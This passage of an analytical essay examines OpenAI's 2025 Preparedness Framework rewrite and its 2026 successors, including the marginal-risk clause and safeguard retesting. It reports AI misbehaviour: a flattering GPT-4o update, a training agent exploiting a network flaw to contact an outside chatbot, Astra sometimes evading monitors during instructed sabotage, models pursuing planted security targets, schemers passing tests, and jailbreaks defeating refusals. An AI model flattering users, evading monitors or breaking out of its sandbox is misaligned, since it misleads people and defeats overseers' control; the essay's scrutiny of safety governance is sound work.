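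Still, the nuclear case shows that "the most severe risks" only loosely describes what Version 2 tracks, because the criteria pick out severe risks that OpenAI believes it can test for itself. OpenAI could not measure nuclear risk because of secrecy, yet it made that risk a Research Category and promised further study, while persuasion, which it had been measuring for more than a year, got no category at all. OpenAI must therefore have thought that persuasion could not cause severe harm, or that the framework was the wrong tool for it.

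### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An early test of this division of labour came on 25 April 2025, ten days after OpenAI published Version 2, when the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost everything they wrote. It also endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and said in early May that its pre-release checks had not included a test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. In early trials, users had liked the new version.

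The episode fits OpenAI's sorting of risks fairly well. Flattery on this scale might have hurt some vulnerable people, but the harm was neither immediate nor beyond repair. OpenAI restored the old model within days through its ordinary product process, and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches.

Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have prevented the mistake. The beta's persuasion levels were based on how well a model could change people's minds, but a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think, so GPT-4o could have scored the same before and after the update.

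But the early trials offer some support for Mowshowitz's worry. The people the model flattered rated it highly, so one of OpenAI's signals was misleading. Other users noticed the flattery because it was crude. Monitoring after release works only if someone recognises the harm, so a subtler model might have stayed in use for much longer.

### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 framework

Some members of the European Parliament were making a similar complaint about regulators in April 2025. According to Goldman and Kahn, the members worried that the latest draft of the EU's code of practice for AI companies made testing models for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published that July, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess.

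OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet that code and California's law on frontier AI. One section covers harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. This is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier. California's law does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so the category comes from the European code.

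The section on manipulation is very thin. OpenAI placed it under the heading "Risk tiers" but did not define any tiers, while cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control each have three, with descriptions and examples. OpenAI estimated how likely and how severe the harm would be for those three areas but not for manipulation, where it was "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It called the subject nascent, which is a strange word for a risk that it had divided into four levels in December 2023 and had rated its own models on until early 2025.

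Nuclear risk returned in much the same way. The new document includes it in the CBRN category, but OpenAI repeated its point about classified information, and the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

OpenAI had to address manipulation in the 2026 document to follow the code, whatever it thought of the risk, so the document is not an admission that the 2025 decision was wrong. The document also sets a much lower bar for severity, which is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A risk can easily meet that standard without meeting Version 2's, which OpenAI left in force.

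OpenAI wrote in the document that many manipulation risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, and not through testing the model beforehand. This is clearer than anything in Version 2, and it matches what the anonymous researcher had told Goldman and Kahn. It also better explains why OpenAI left persuasion out of the Research Categories, which exist to develop tests. OpenAI wrote this a year after the decision, however, and may have arrived at the reason later. If it already held this view in April 2025, its main reason for leaving persuasion out was that testing before release was the wrong remedy, and the severity of the harm was secondary.

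Removing persuasion has also made the decision to remove it hard to check. The categories that OpenAI kept have a public record, including the September 2026 finding that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Persuasion has had no such record since early 2025, when OpenAI released o3 without a persuasion rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the same three Tracked Categories as Version 2. Outsiders cannot tell from these ratings whether OpenAI's models are still at Medium for persuasion or have already passed the beta's High level.

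## The argument from experience with the first version

OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion for about eleven months when it dropped the category, and it presented Version 2 as the product of that kind of experience. It had already given this reason before the launches of April 2025. In a note dated 7 February for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) credited the coming revision to "real-world testing, expert feedback, and emerging research" over the previous year.

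The strength of this reason depends on what OpenAI had experienced. It had published findings under the beta for six releases, and none of those models had reached High, even without safeguards. So the beta's strictest rules, which could block a release or stop development, had never applied. OpenAI had plenty of practice running tests and filling in scorecards, but none handling a model too dangerous to release under its own rules. Four of its lessons are specific enough to check against that record.

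### Removing Low and Medium

OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". The text of the beta seems to contradict this, since its most important rule allowed a release only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or below.

But the rule allowing the release of models rated "Medium or below" is easy to write without the word "Medium". On a scale of four levels, it means "not High or Critical". Staff had to know where High began, but the line between Low and Medium made no difference to what they could release.

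o3-mini shows this in practice. In January 2025 it became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, and none of the beta's three main rules treated it differently as a result. OpenAI could still release it and develop it further, and did not have to tighten security. The same was true a few weeks later when deep research became the first model to reach Medium for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's claim is therefore true in that moving from Low to Medium triggered nothing, but it is misleading about the top of the Medium range, where the release rule applied. Medium also never had to serve as a target for safeguards, but only because no model had scored High, so the lack of use does not show that the target was useless.

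The levels were also useful to the public, who could see from o3-mini's Medium rating that a capability was growing well before any rule took effect. The equivalent finding for o3 was only that it was below High. Version 2 did add an earlier trigger, under which staff start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. This is more practical than a Medium rating that required no work, but OpenAI doesn't have to announce when a model reaches that point.

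### Retesting a model after adding safeguards

In Version 2, OpenAI called the beta's method of retesting a protected model "flawed", and a made-up example shows why.

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests and asks the questions again. The model refuses 95 and answers two correctly. By the beta's method, the danger appears almost gone, but the training has not removed any of the model's knowledge. Then somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the refusals, perhaps by presenting each question as research for a novel. The model again answers 60 questions correctly. The retest measured only how the model responds to plain requests, but a determined attacker will also try jailbreaks.

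In the biology tests on o3, the release version refused the questions about operational planning, while the helpful-only version answered some of them correctly. Retesting the release version would therefore have shown almost nothing about what a successful jailbreak could extract.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices for the website AI Lab Watch, agreed with OpenAI on this point. He called the old method "totally inadequate" because refusals usually work on direct questions but are not robust. He thought the new framework's main routes to preventing misuse were valid.

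This is the most convincing of the four lessons, though little of it came from experience with the beta. People were jailbreaking ChatGPT soon after its launch in late 2022, a year before OpenAI published the beta. Since no model had scored High, OpenAI had never needed a retest to justify a release. It probably found the flaw by thinking more carefully about the method.

OpenAI's examples of better measures in Version 2 include how many resources an attacker needs to succeed, how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI reported that Astra, its first Critical model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests are far more informative than a retest with plain questions. But Version 2 lacks the public pass mark that the beta had for its poorer test,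 and OpenAI gave none with the Astra figure, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortable or marginal.

### Drills and red-teaming

In Version 2, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority so that it could concentrate on continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. That makes sense for the safeguards, because an occasional exercise reveals little about a system that changes every month. But more red-teaming does not make up for less drilling, because drills test how staff respond. Version 2 also kept a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, which staff would presumably handle better if they had practised it.

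On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

A month earlier, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts. If staff could not establish by then that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, they missed the limit by about two hours. Detection worked but staff responded slowly, a kind of weakness that drills can expose, though nobody can know whether drills would have made the difference. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that cuts off a model's output within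 35 seconds, but only after someone orders it to stop.

### Splitting up model autonomy

In Version 2, OpenAI split the beta's model autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication, because these were distinct risks and self-improvement needed its own tests.

The rating o3-mini received during the beta period does show this problem. A model could reach Medium on autonomy either by acquiring resources or by doing well-specified coding tasks. o3-mini reached it through coding and research engineering, but a reader who saw only "autonomy: Medium" might have thought the model was learning to survive on its own.

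The confusion in the first version justifies three separate categories, but it does not explain why OpenAI demoted long-range autonomy and self-replication to Research Categories. OpenAI attributed the demotion to immature threat models.

The demotion weakens OpenAI's commitment to publish, because it promises test results for each Tracked Category but only summaries "where feasible" for research areas. Stein-Perlman also found it unclear what long-range autonomy would trigger. Version 2 lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a "potential response" if the model is also High in a Tracked Category. If a model is High in biology and can work alone for days, Version 2 does not make clear whether OpenAI must show that it has safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Stein-Perlman could find a clear requirement of that kind only for cybersecurity.

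### What OpenAI took from Anthropic

OpenAI acknowledged that some of the experience came from other companies. It modelled its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports on a pair of reports in Anthropic's policy. This arrangement fixes the flaw in retesting, where refusals could make a capable model look incapable. The Capabilities Report relies on tests of a model that hardly ever refuses, and the evidence about safeguards goes into the Safeguards Report.

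OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next, so a typical launch may need few new ones. This saves a lot of work, but it also means an error in an early Safeguards Report could carry over into many later releases.

### Promises missing from the change log

OpenAI seems to have learned something else from the beta that it did not list. Stein-Perlman quotes the old text's promises that OpenAI would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" and that independent auditors would check its scorecards. Version 2 weakens both promises, and the change log mentions neither change. The looser rule on testing methods replaces the first promise, and outside evaluation now happens if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

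Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He could have meant the fine-tuned models that OpenAI releases or the special versions that testers were supposed to make. He was right about the omission in either case, but the special versions matter more.

Testing a model that almost never refuses reveals what it already knows. Extra training, on virology for instance, might teach it more, which would bring the test closer to the worst case. Leaving out that training is hardest to defend when the risk being tested is theft of the weights, because a thief can retrain a model just as easily as someone who downloads it legally.

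Goldman and Kahn did not quote a reply from OpenAI to Adler. The closest thing to one is OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times a few days earlier that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods. That does not explain why OpenAI dropped a promise it had made in the beta version of the framework.

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored both promises. This is slightly harsh, since OpenAI had reported a fine-tuned test of GPT-4o and several outside groups had tested o3, though testing a model is not the same as auditing the company's scorecard. He called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest", and that description also fits the change on fine-tuning. A company can legitimately learn from experience that a promise is impractical. But OpenAI should then have listed the change and given its reason, so that readers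 could judge whether the promise or the company's practice was at fault.

### Stein-Perlman's verdict on the whole

Stein-Perlman considered Version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". His praise is somewhat more credible because he regards OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety. He liked the new Research Categories and was glad that OpenAI had removed "unknown unknowns" because, he said, the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

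Several of his objections concern the thresholds. In biology, OpenAI did not specify whether a High model has to help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand. In cybersecurity the definition depends on automation, so a model that made human hackers far more productive without replacing them might not count.

He also noticed a gap in the reasoning about tests. OpenAI wrote that it treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. So a score below the threshold does not show that the model is below it. The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which Version 2 does not include. For example, if better tools could add 15 points, a model that scores 42% against a limit of 54% should count as over the limit.

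Stein-Perlman's most serious objection was to OpenAI's ideas for showing that a model is not misaligned, which include red-teaming it and checking how earlier models behaved in use. A scheming model could behave well in every test and take a harmful action only rarely, after release. He thought behavioural tests could not provide strong evidence that a model was not scheming in this way.

OpenAI's later findings support Stein-Perlman. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. OpenAI saw a need for ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. It also reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but this is the type of behavioural evidence he distrusted.

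### Whether OpenAI kept to its plans for Version 2

In Version 2, OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, and said it expected another update before any of its models reached Critical.

The first review was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI had published no revised version by then, and six weeks later it was still calling the existing framework the foundation of its approach. It may have reviewed the framework and decided to change nothing. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish the result of a review, so outsiders can't check whether it met the deadline.

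The expected update had not come when OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. OpenAI quoted the definition from Version 2, and the words "Preparedness Framework" in its announcement still linked to the April 2025 post. It released the model two days later under the same framework.

An expectation is weaker than a promise, but OpenAI had enough notice to start writing a safeguard standard for Critical models, even though its first public warning about Astra came only 25 days before the final rating. It had known since April 2025 that Version 2 contained no such standard, and it had rated a model High in cybersecurity six months before the warning.

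OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra by encrypting checkpoints, isolating the model more strictly, monitoring its reasoning and actions, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. These measures amount to a first attempt at a Critical standard, but OpenAI described them in launch announcements and did not add them to the framework.

### The revision announced in August 2026

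On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards "across training and deployment" and to suit more capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) used the stronger word "rewriting". OpenAI's reasons for changing the framework had changed a good deal since the previous revision.

| | April 2025 | August 2026 |
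|---|---|---|
| Experience cited | A year of research and deployment, with no particular incident | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| Where OpenAI saw the danger | Mostly after release | Also during training and internal testing |
| Pace of development | Faster releases need faster tests | OpenAI slows its training to strengthen its safeguards |
| Main remedy | Safeguards matched to each risk, and automated tests | Monitoring, alignment and security throughout training |
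| Other developers | Their growing number makes sharing important | Not a stated reason |

The later argument from experience is much stronger, because OpenAI could point to an event and the gap it exposed. The main model in the break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so tests before release could not have caught the problem. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

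The break-in also led to a new test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation the agents had been working on and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. No lesson in the 2025 change log connects a failure to a changed practice this clearly.

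There was a dispute the same week over who was doing this work. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the account of that report in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and acknowledged only one change of leadership. The Next Web added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August, the day OpenAI announced the revision.

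Both accounts could be partly true, since a team can keep its name while much of its work moves elsewhere. Even breaking up the Preparedness team completely would not have violated Version 2. The beta gave the team a central part in testing, but Version 2 does not mention the team and assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's safety leaders. Still, if OpenAI changes its rules based on experience, it needs to keep the staff who have that experience.

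As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a Version 3. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers document the case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which could mean a new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

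OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release it depends more on alignment, automatic filters and investigations of misuse.

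The new rules cover much of what OpenAI had said the revised framework would do, but they are in a post on the company's website. Version 2 requires the Safety Advisory Group to review any proposed change to the framework, but not changes to a website post. Until OpenAI moves the rules into the framework, it can loosen them through a less formal process.

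## Competition as a stated reason and a suspected one

OpenAI also said it rewrote the framework because more companies were building frontier models, which made sharing safety methods more important. Critics suspected that OpenAI was afraid of falling behind competitors and had weakened its rules to give itself more room to release models. Both claims could be true. One would expect more disclosure if OpenAI mainly wanted to share its methods, and looser rules on what could delay a launch if rivalry drove the rewrite.

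### The field in early 2025

Five competitors released important models in the three months before Version 2.

| Company | Model | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, 20 January | No comparable document |
| xAI | Grok 3, 17 February | Draft, 10 February |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Revised 31 March |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Revised 4 February |
| Meta | Llama 4, 5 April | First version, 3 February |

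The Chinese company DeepSeek caused the biggest shock with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. On 27 January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that a new competitor was "invigorating" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". By his account, a rival's model affected OpenAI's schedule, although he was talking about products and not safety rules.

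Altman sounded more relaxed by April. In the TED interview four days before the rewrite, Chris Anderson asked how much DeepSeek had shaken him. Altman replied that DeepSeek's launch had not seemed to affect ChatGPT's growth, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He expected very smart models to be "commoditized to some degree" and thought OpenAI would have to win by building the best product. Needing the best product still gives OpenAI a reason to release often.

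Altman also defended frequent releases on safety grounds. When Anderson brought up the departures from OpenAI's safety team, Altman pointed to the company's track record. Anderson objected that a good record proves little about much more powerful systems. Altman agreed that the stakes were rising, but said OpenAI learns to make its systems safe by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". That belief would be a reason to release models often even without rivals.

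The safety frameworks in the table came out close together because Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and others had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such documents by the Paris summit of February 2025.

OpenAI had already decided to revise the framework by 7 February, when it called the update "forthcoming". Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 came out later, so they did not prompt the revision, though they may have influenced its wording. R1 might have prompted it, since it had come out 18 days before OpenAI's statement, but OpenAI attributed the revision to experience.

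### Sharing as a reason

OpenAI had favoured sharing its approach to preparedness long before 2025. In the beta version of the framework, it encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies, so growth in the number of AI developers can at most have strengthened its existing reason for sharing.

OpenAI did disclose more on the day of the rewrite. That evening, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains the company's answers to a voluntary questionnaire on managing AI risks. But OpenAI could have made this disclosure under the beta. Its answers also mixed the two versions of the framework, describing a scorecard of "post-mitigation risk", as in the beta, alongside Version 2's requirement for safeguards on High models.

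OpenAI has stood by the premise that powerful models will spread, writing in a later action plan on cybersecurity that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long. That premise also suggests that a company's own protections now achieve less, which is the idea behind the marginal-risk clause in section 4.3 of Version 2.

### How the marginal-risk clause works

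Marginal risk is the risk that one more release adds to what is already there. If a dangerous model is free to download, another company that locks up an equally capable one may prevent little harm. OpenAI turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
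2. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
3. It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
5. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that claim.

OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the same capability area. A rival's release of a hacking model without adequate safeguards would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

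The clause leaves open who does the confirming, who receives the information and whether OpenAI must restore its safeguards if the rival improves. It also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, while the blog post and the change log mention only releases. This difference probably matters little, because OpenAI could hardly test a model it had no access to.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is slightly misleading, because Version 2 allows the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards whatever rivals do, and OpenAI released Astra that way. A rival's release can change how strong the safeguards have to be.

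Rivals also appear in a less noticed part of Version 2. Section 4.2 lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, including the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group is supposed to review other companies' models that have crossed a threshold and any public evidence of their safeguards. Section 4.2 includes none of the conditions in section 4.3. One can read the two sections together, so that any allowance for a rival's model has to meet those conditions. But the group could also decide that weaker safeguards were sufficient because a similar model was already available, and OpenAI might not regard that as an adjustment it had to announce.

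An outsider would struggle to notice, because Version 2 contains no published pass mark for OpenAI to lower.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose OpenAI sells a model rated High in cybersecurity and gives its full hacking abilities only to customers who have verified their identity. A rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download. The rival trained it to refuse requests for attacks, but users remove the refusals within a week. OpenAI now wants to drop its identity checks and rely on monitoring.

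OpenAI's staff must first establish that the rival's model is High, and their usual tests may give a borderline result. OpenAI benefits here from a finding of High, whereas it benefits from a lower finding when it rates its own model, because it then needs fewer safeguards. Version 2 allows "holistic judgment" in borderline cases, which leaves room for either bias.

Overall risk is harder to assess. Suppose 100 criminal groups want such a tool, and 60 of them have the skill and hardware to run the rival's model. OpenAI's identity checks no longer keep the capability from those 60. The other 40 need a ready-made service, and without the checks they can sign up for OpenAI's. If monitoring catches 30 of them, the remaining 10 gain the capability, so the number of groups with such a tool rises from 60 to 70. Version 2 doesn't specify whether this is a meaningful increase, and in a real case all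 of these numbers would be guesses.

The last two conditions are easy to meet. A sentence in a system card would probably count as public acknowledgement. The rival's model has no working safeguards, so almost anything OpenAI keeps will be more protective. The promise to stay more protective than the rival therefore restrains OpenAI least when the rival is most careless, which is also when OpenAI is most likely to want to use the clause.

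### Realism or permission

The argument for the clause is that safeguards turn away legitimate users, such as people who defend computer networks, which is hard to justify if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A company that expects to make exceptions should also state in advance when it will make them. The public acknowledgement matters because without it OpenAI could lower its standards without telling outsiders.

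Anthropic and Google had written similar exceptions before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google's February 2025 framework made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Neither company promised to stay more protective than the rival, so OpenAI's clause was stricter on that point. These precedents make it less likely that OpenAI invented the clause for its April launches, though competition could have led all three companies to write these exceptions.

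Critics saw the clause as a retreat. TechCrunch headlined its 15 April story *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* and attributed the change to competitive pressure. The story also mentioned a court brief that 12 former employees had filed the week before in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. City AM had already linked the short testing times reported by the Financial Times to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. These reports gave readers reasons to distrust OpenAI, but they were not direct evidence of why the company wrote the clause.

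Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure "really governs their decisions". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The article quoted the blog post's first sentence about the clause but not the next, which listed OpenAI's conditions.

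The condition about staying more protective does limit a race to the bottom. If companies A and B both have this clause and B's safeguards are weaker, A may lower its own to just above B's level. B can't then cite A as a reason to lower its safeguards, because it would have to remain more protective than A. B could lower them only if some company C had even weaker ones, so the lowering stops just above the level of the least careful developer with a comparable model.

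However, one careless developer can set that floor for everyone, and DeepSeek had just shown that a company outside the usual group could publish a strong model for anyone to download. So "permission to follow the least careful developer" is a fair description of the clause, if one adds that OpenAI has to stay somewhat more careful than that developer, though Version 2 does not specify how much.

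The clause might also discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, because the rival would gain less if OpenAI could relax some of its own in response. This could work on a company competing for the same customers, but it would do little to restrain a developer that gives its model away.

### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have publicly invoked the clause. A brief acknowledgement in a system card could have gone unnoticed, but it would probably have made news given the attention the clause received in 2025.

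The clause did not make it easier to launch o3 and o4-mini that week. Both models were below High, so they did not need the safeguards that OpenAI could have relaxed in response to a rival's release. If o3 was not a High model, it is also unlikely that any competitor had one by then.

OpenAI came closer to this kind of reasoning in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, the open model that Altman had promised at TED. OpenAI found that even a version trained for misuse did not reach High, so the clause did not apply. But OpenAI also argued in the model card that existing open models already came close to matching that version on most of the biology tests. It could make this argument about marginal risk without invoking section 4.3.

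The most important test so far came a year later with Astra. OpenAI did not mention the clause when it announced stricter security for the model on 7 August 2026, or in its post of 18 August. According to Axios, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that day that OpenAI felt an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of progress at other companies. So OpenAI expected rivals to build similar models and still strengthened its own safeguards.

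This is good evidence against the strongest form of Marcus's view, that competition always wins. It is weaker evidence about April 2025, because by August 2026 OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may also have had no grounds for using the clause, since nobody had publicly shown that a rival had a Critical model with weaker safeguards.

The law has also made the marginal-risk clause less useful. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no marginal-risk clause. It prohibits OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until added safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI must also publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. So even if OpenAI lowered its safeguards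 under Version 2, it would still have to meet the Frontier Governance Framework's standard.

A company can also fall short of its rules without invoking an exception. Fortune reported in the same article a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. If the claim is right, OpenAI applied weaker safeguards than it had promised without using the clause. Competition could therefore have affected OpenAI's safeguards even though the company has not publicly invoked the clause.

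### Inferring a motive from the clause

The clause shows that OpenAI was thinking about what its rivals might do, but not that rivalry caused the rewrite. OpenAI could have wanted the option of lowering its safeguards without expecting to need it soon. For the same reason, competition may have been important when OpenAI wrote the clause, even though it has not used the option.

The details fit a mixture of motives better than either one alone. OpenAI promised a public acknowledgement and said it would stay more protective than its rivals, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted freedom to match them. But it didn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk or ask an outside body to confirm what the rival had done, as it could have if it was worried mainly about pointless safeguards.

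Strict rules can also serve a company's commercial interests. When OpenAI proposed expanding the requirements in California in August 2026, Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that large companies like OpenAI might absorb costs that competitors could not. If OpenAI can gain from both looser and stricter rules, whether it loosened or tightened a rule is poor evidence of why it did so.

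Altman has since treated competition as an obstacle to safety. In September 2026 he told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with AI's risks. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. These statements make it more plausible that competition had affected OpenAI's safety decisions before, but neither explains the 2025 rewrite.

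Internal drafts would be much better evidence. If section 4.3 was already in a draft from late 2024, R1 did not prompt it. If OpenAI added it in the last week of January, while Altman was promising to bring releases forward, the critics' explanation would look much stronger.

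## What the order of the three launches shows

Without those drafts, the best evidence about the date is the order of the launches. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the day before Version 2 replaced the beta, and o3 and o4-mini the day after. How much this order mattered depends on what each version of the framework required for each model.

### Why GPT-4.1 had no system card

OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not "frontier" and did not need one, according to the news article *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. The decision drew criticism, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* notes, and prompted outside researchers to test the model themselves. Some of their results suggested that GPT-4.1 was less aligned than GPT-4o, meaning less likely to behave as its developers intended. At least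 one of these results came from versions with extra training on insecure code, so it may not apply to the model as OpenAI sold it.

Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on the test. OpenAI gave these scores when it announced the model:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
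| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

The claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is defensible. It was the best of the four at fixing software but well behind the reasoning models at science and mathematics. Even in programming it did not set a new record for OpenAI, because deep research had already scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified in February.

It does not explain the missing card, though. In February, OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" but still published a full set of Preparedness results for it, with Medium ratings for CBRN and persuasion and Low for the other two categories. Less than seven weeks later, in its post of 15 April, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed GPT-4.5 among the examples.

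OpenAI could have made a better argument, that GPT-4.1 did not need new tests under the beta framework. The beta called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. GPT-4.1 was much cheaper and faster than GPT-4.5, which suggests that it was smaller and may not have met the condition for new tests.

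The public got no rating for GPT-4.1, though one might have been interesting. OpenAI had rated o3-mini and deep research Medium for model autonomy, largely because of their programming ability, and GPT-4.5 Low. GPT-4.1 beat o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, so it could well have been rated Medium too, although that would not have blocked its release.

### Which models each version covered

| | Beta | Version 2 |
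|---|---|---|
| Models under the release rule | All models | Releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report deals with |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change | Before release, and during development if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk |
| Who settles doubtful cases | Not specified | The Safety Advisory Group |
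| What to publish | No rule for individual models | Results for "major deployments" |

Read literally, the beta's release rule required OpenAI to score every model it released. But OpenAI did not require separate tests for each model, and it could reasonably have inferred GPT-4.1's score from the scores of stronger models. It also promised to record its decisions for the board and staff, not for the public. The beta mentions system cards only as something OpenAI already produced.

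Version 2 gives four examples of releases it covers: frontier models, agents that go substantially beyond earlier ones (even if only OpenAI's staff use them), existing models released under significantly different conditions, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. GPT-4.1 does not clearly fit any of these. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead, though it may shorten or redact this information. It did not define "major" or "frontier".

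So OpenAI broke no rule in the beta framework by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. If it had waited two days for Version 2, it would have had a clearer reason not to test the model, but it would also have had to decide whether a new family of models was a major deployment. If OpenAI had wanted to use Version 2's narrower testing rule, it would have released GPT-4.1 afterward. The earlier release is consistent with wanting to avoid the new promise to publish, but that promise was so loose that OpenAI had little to gain from avoiding it.

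### GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT

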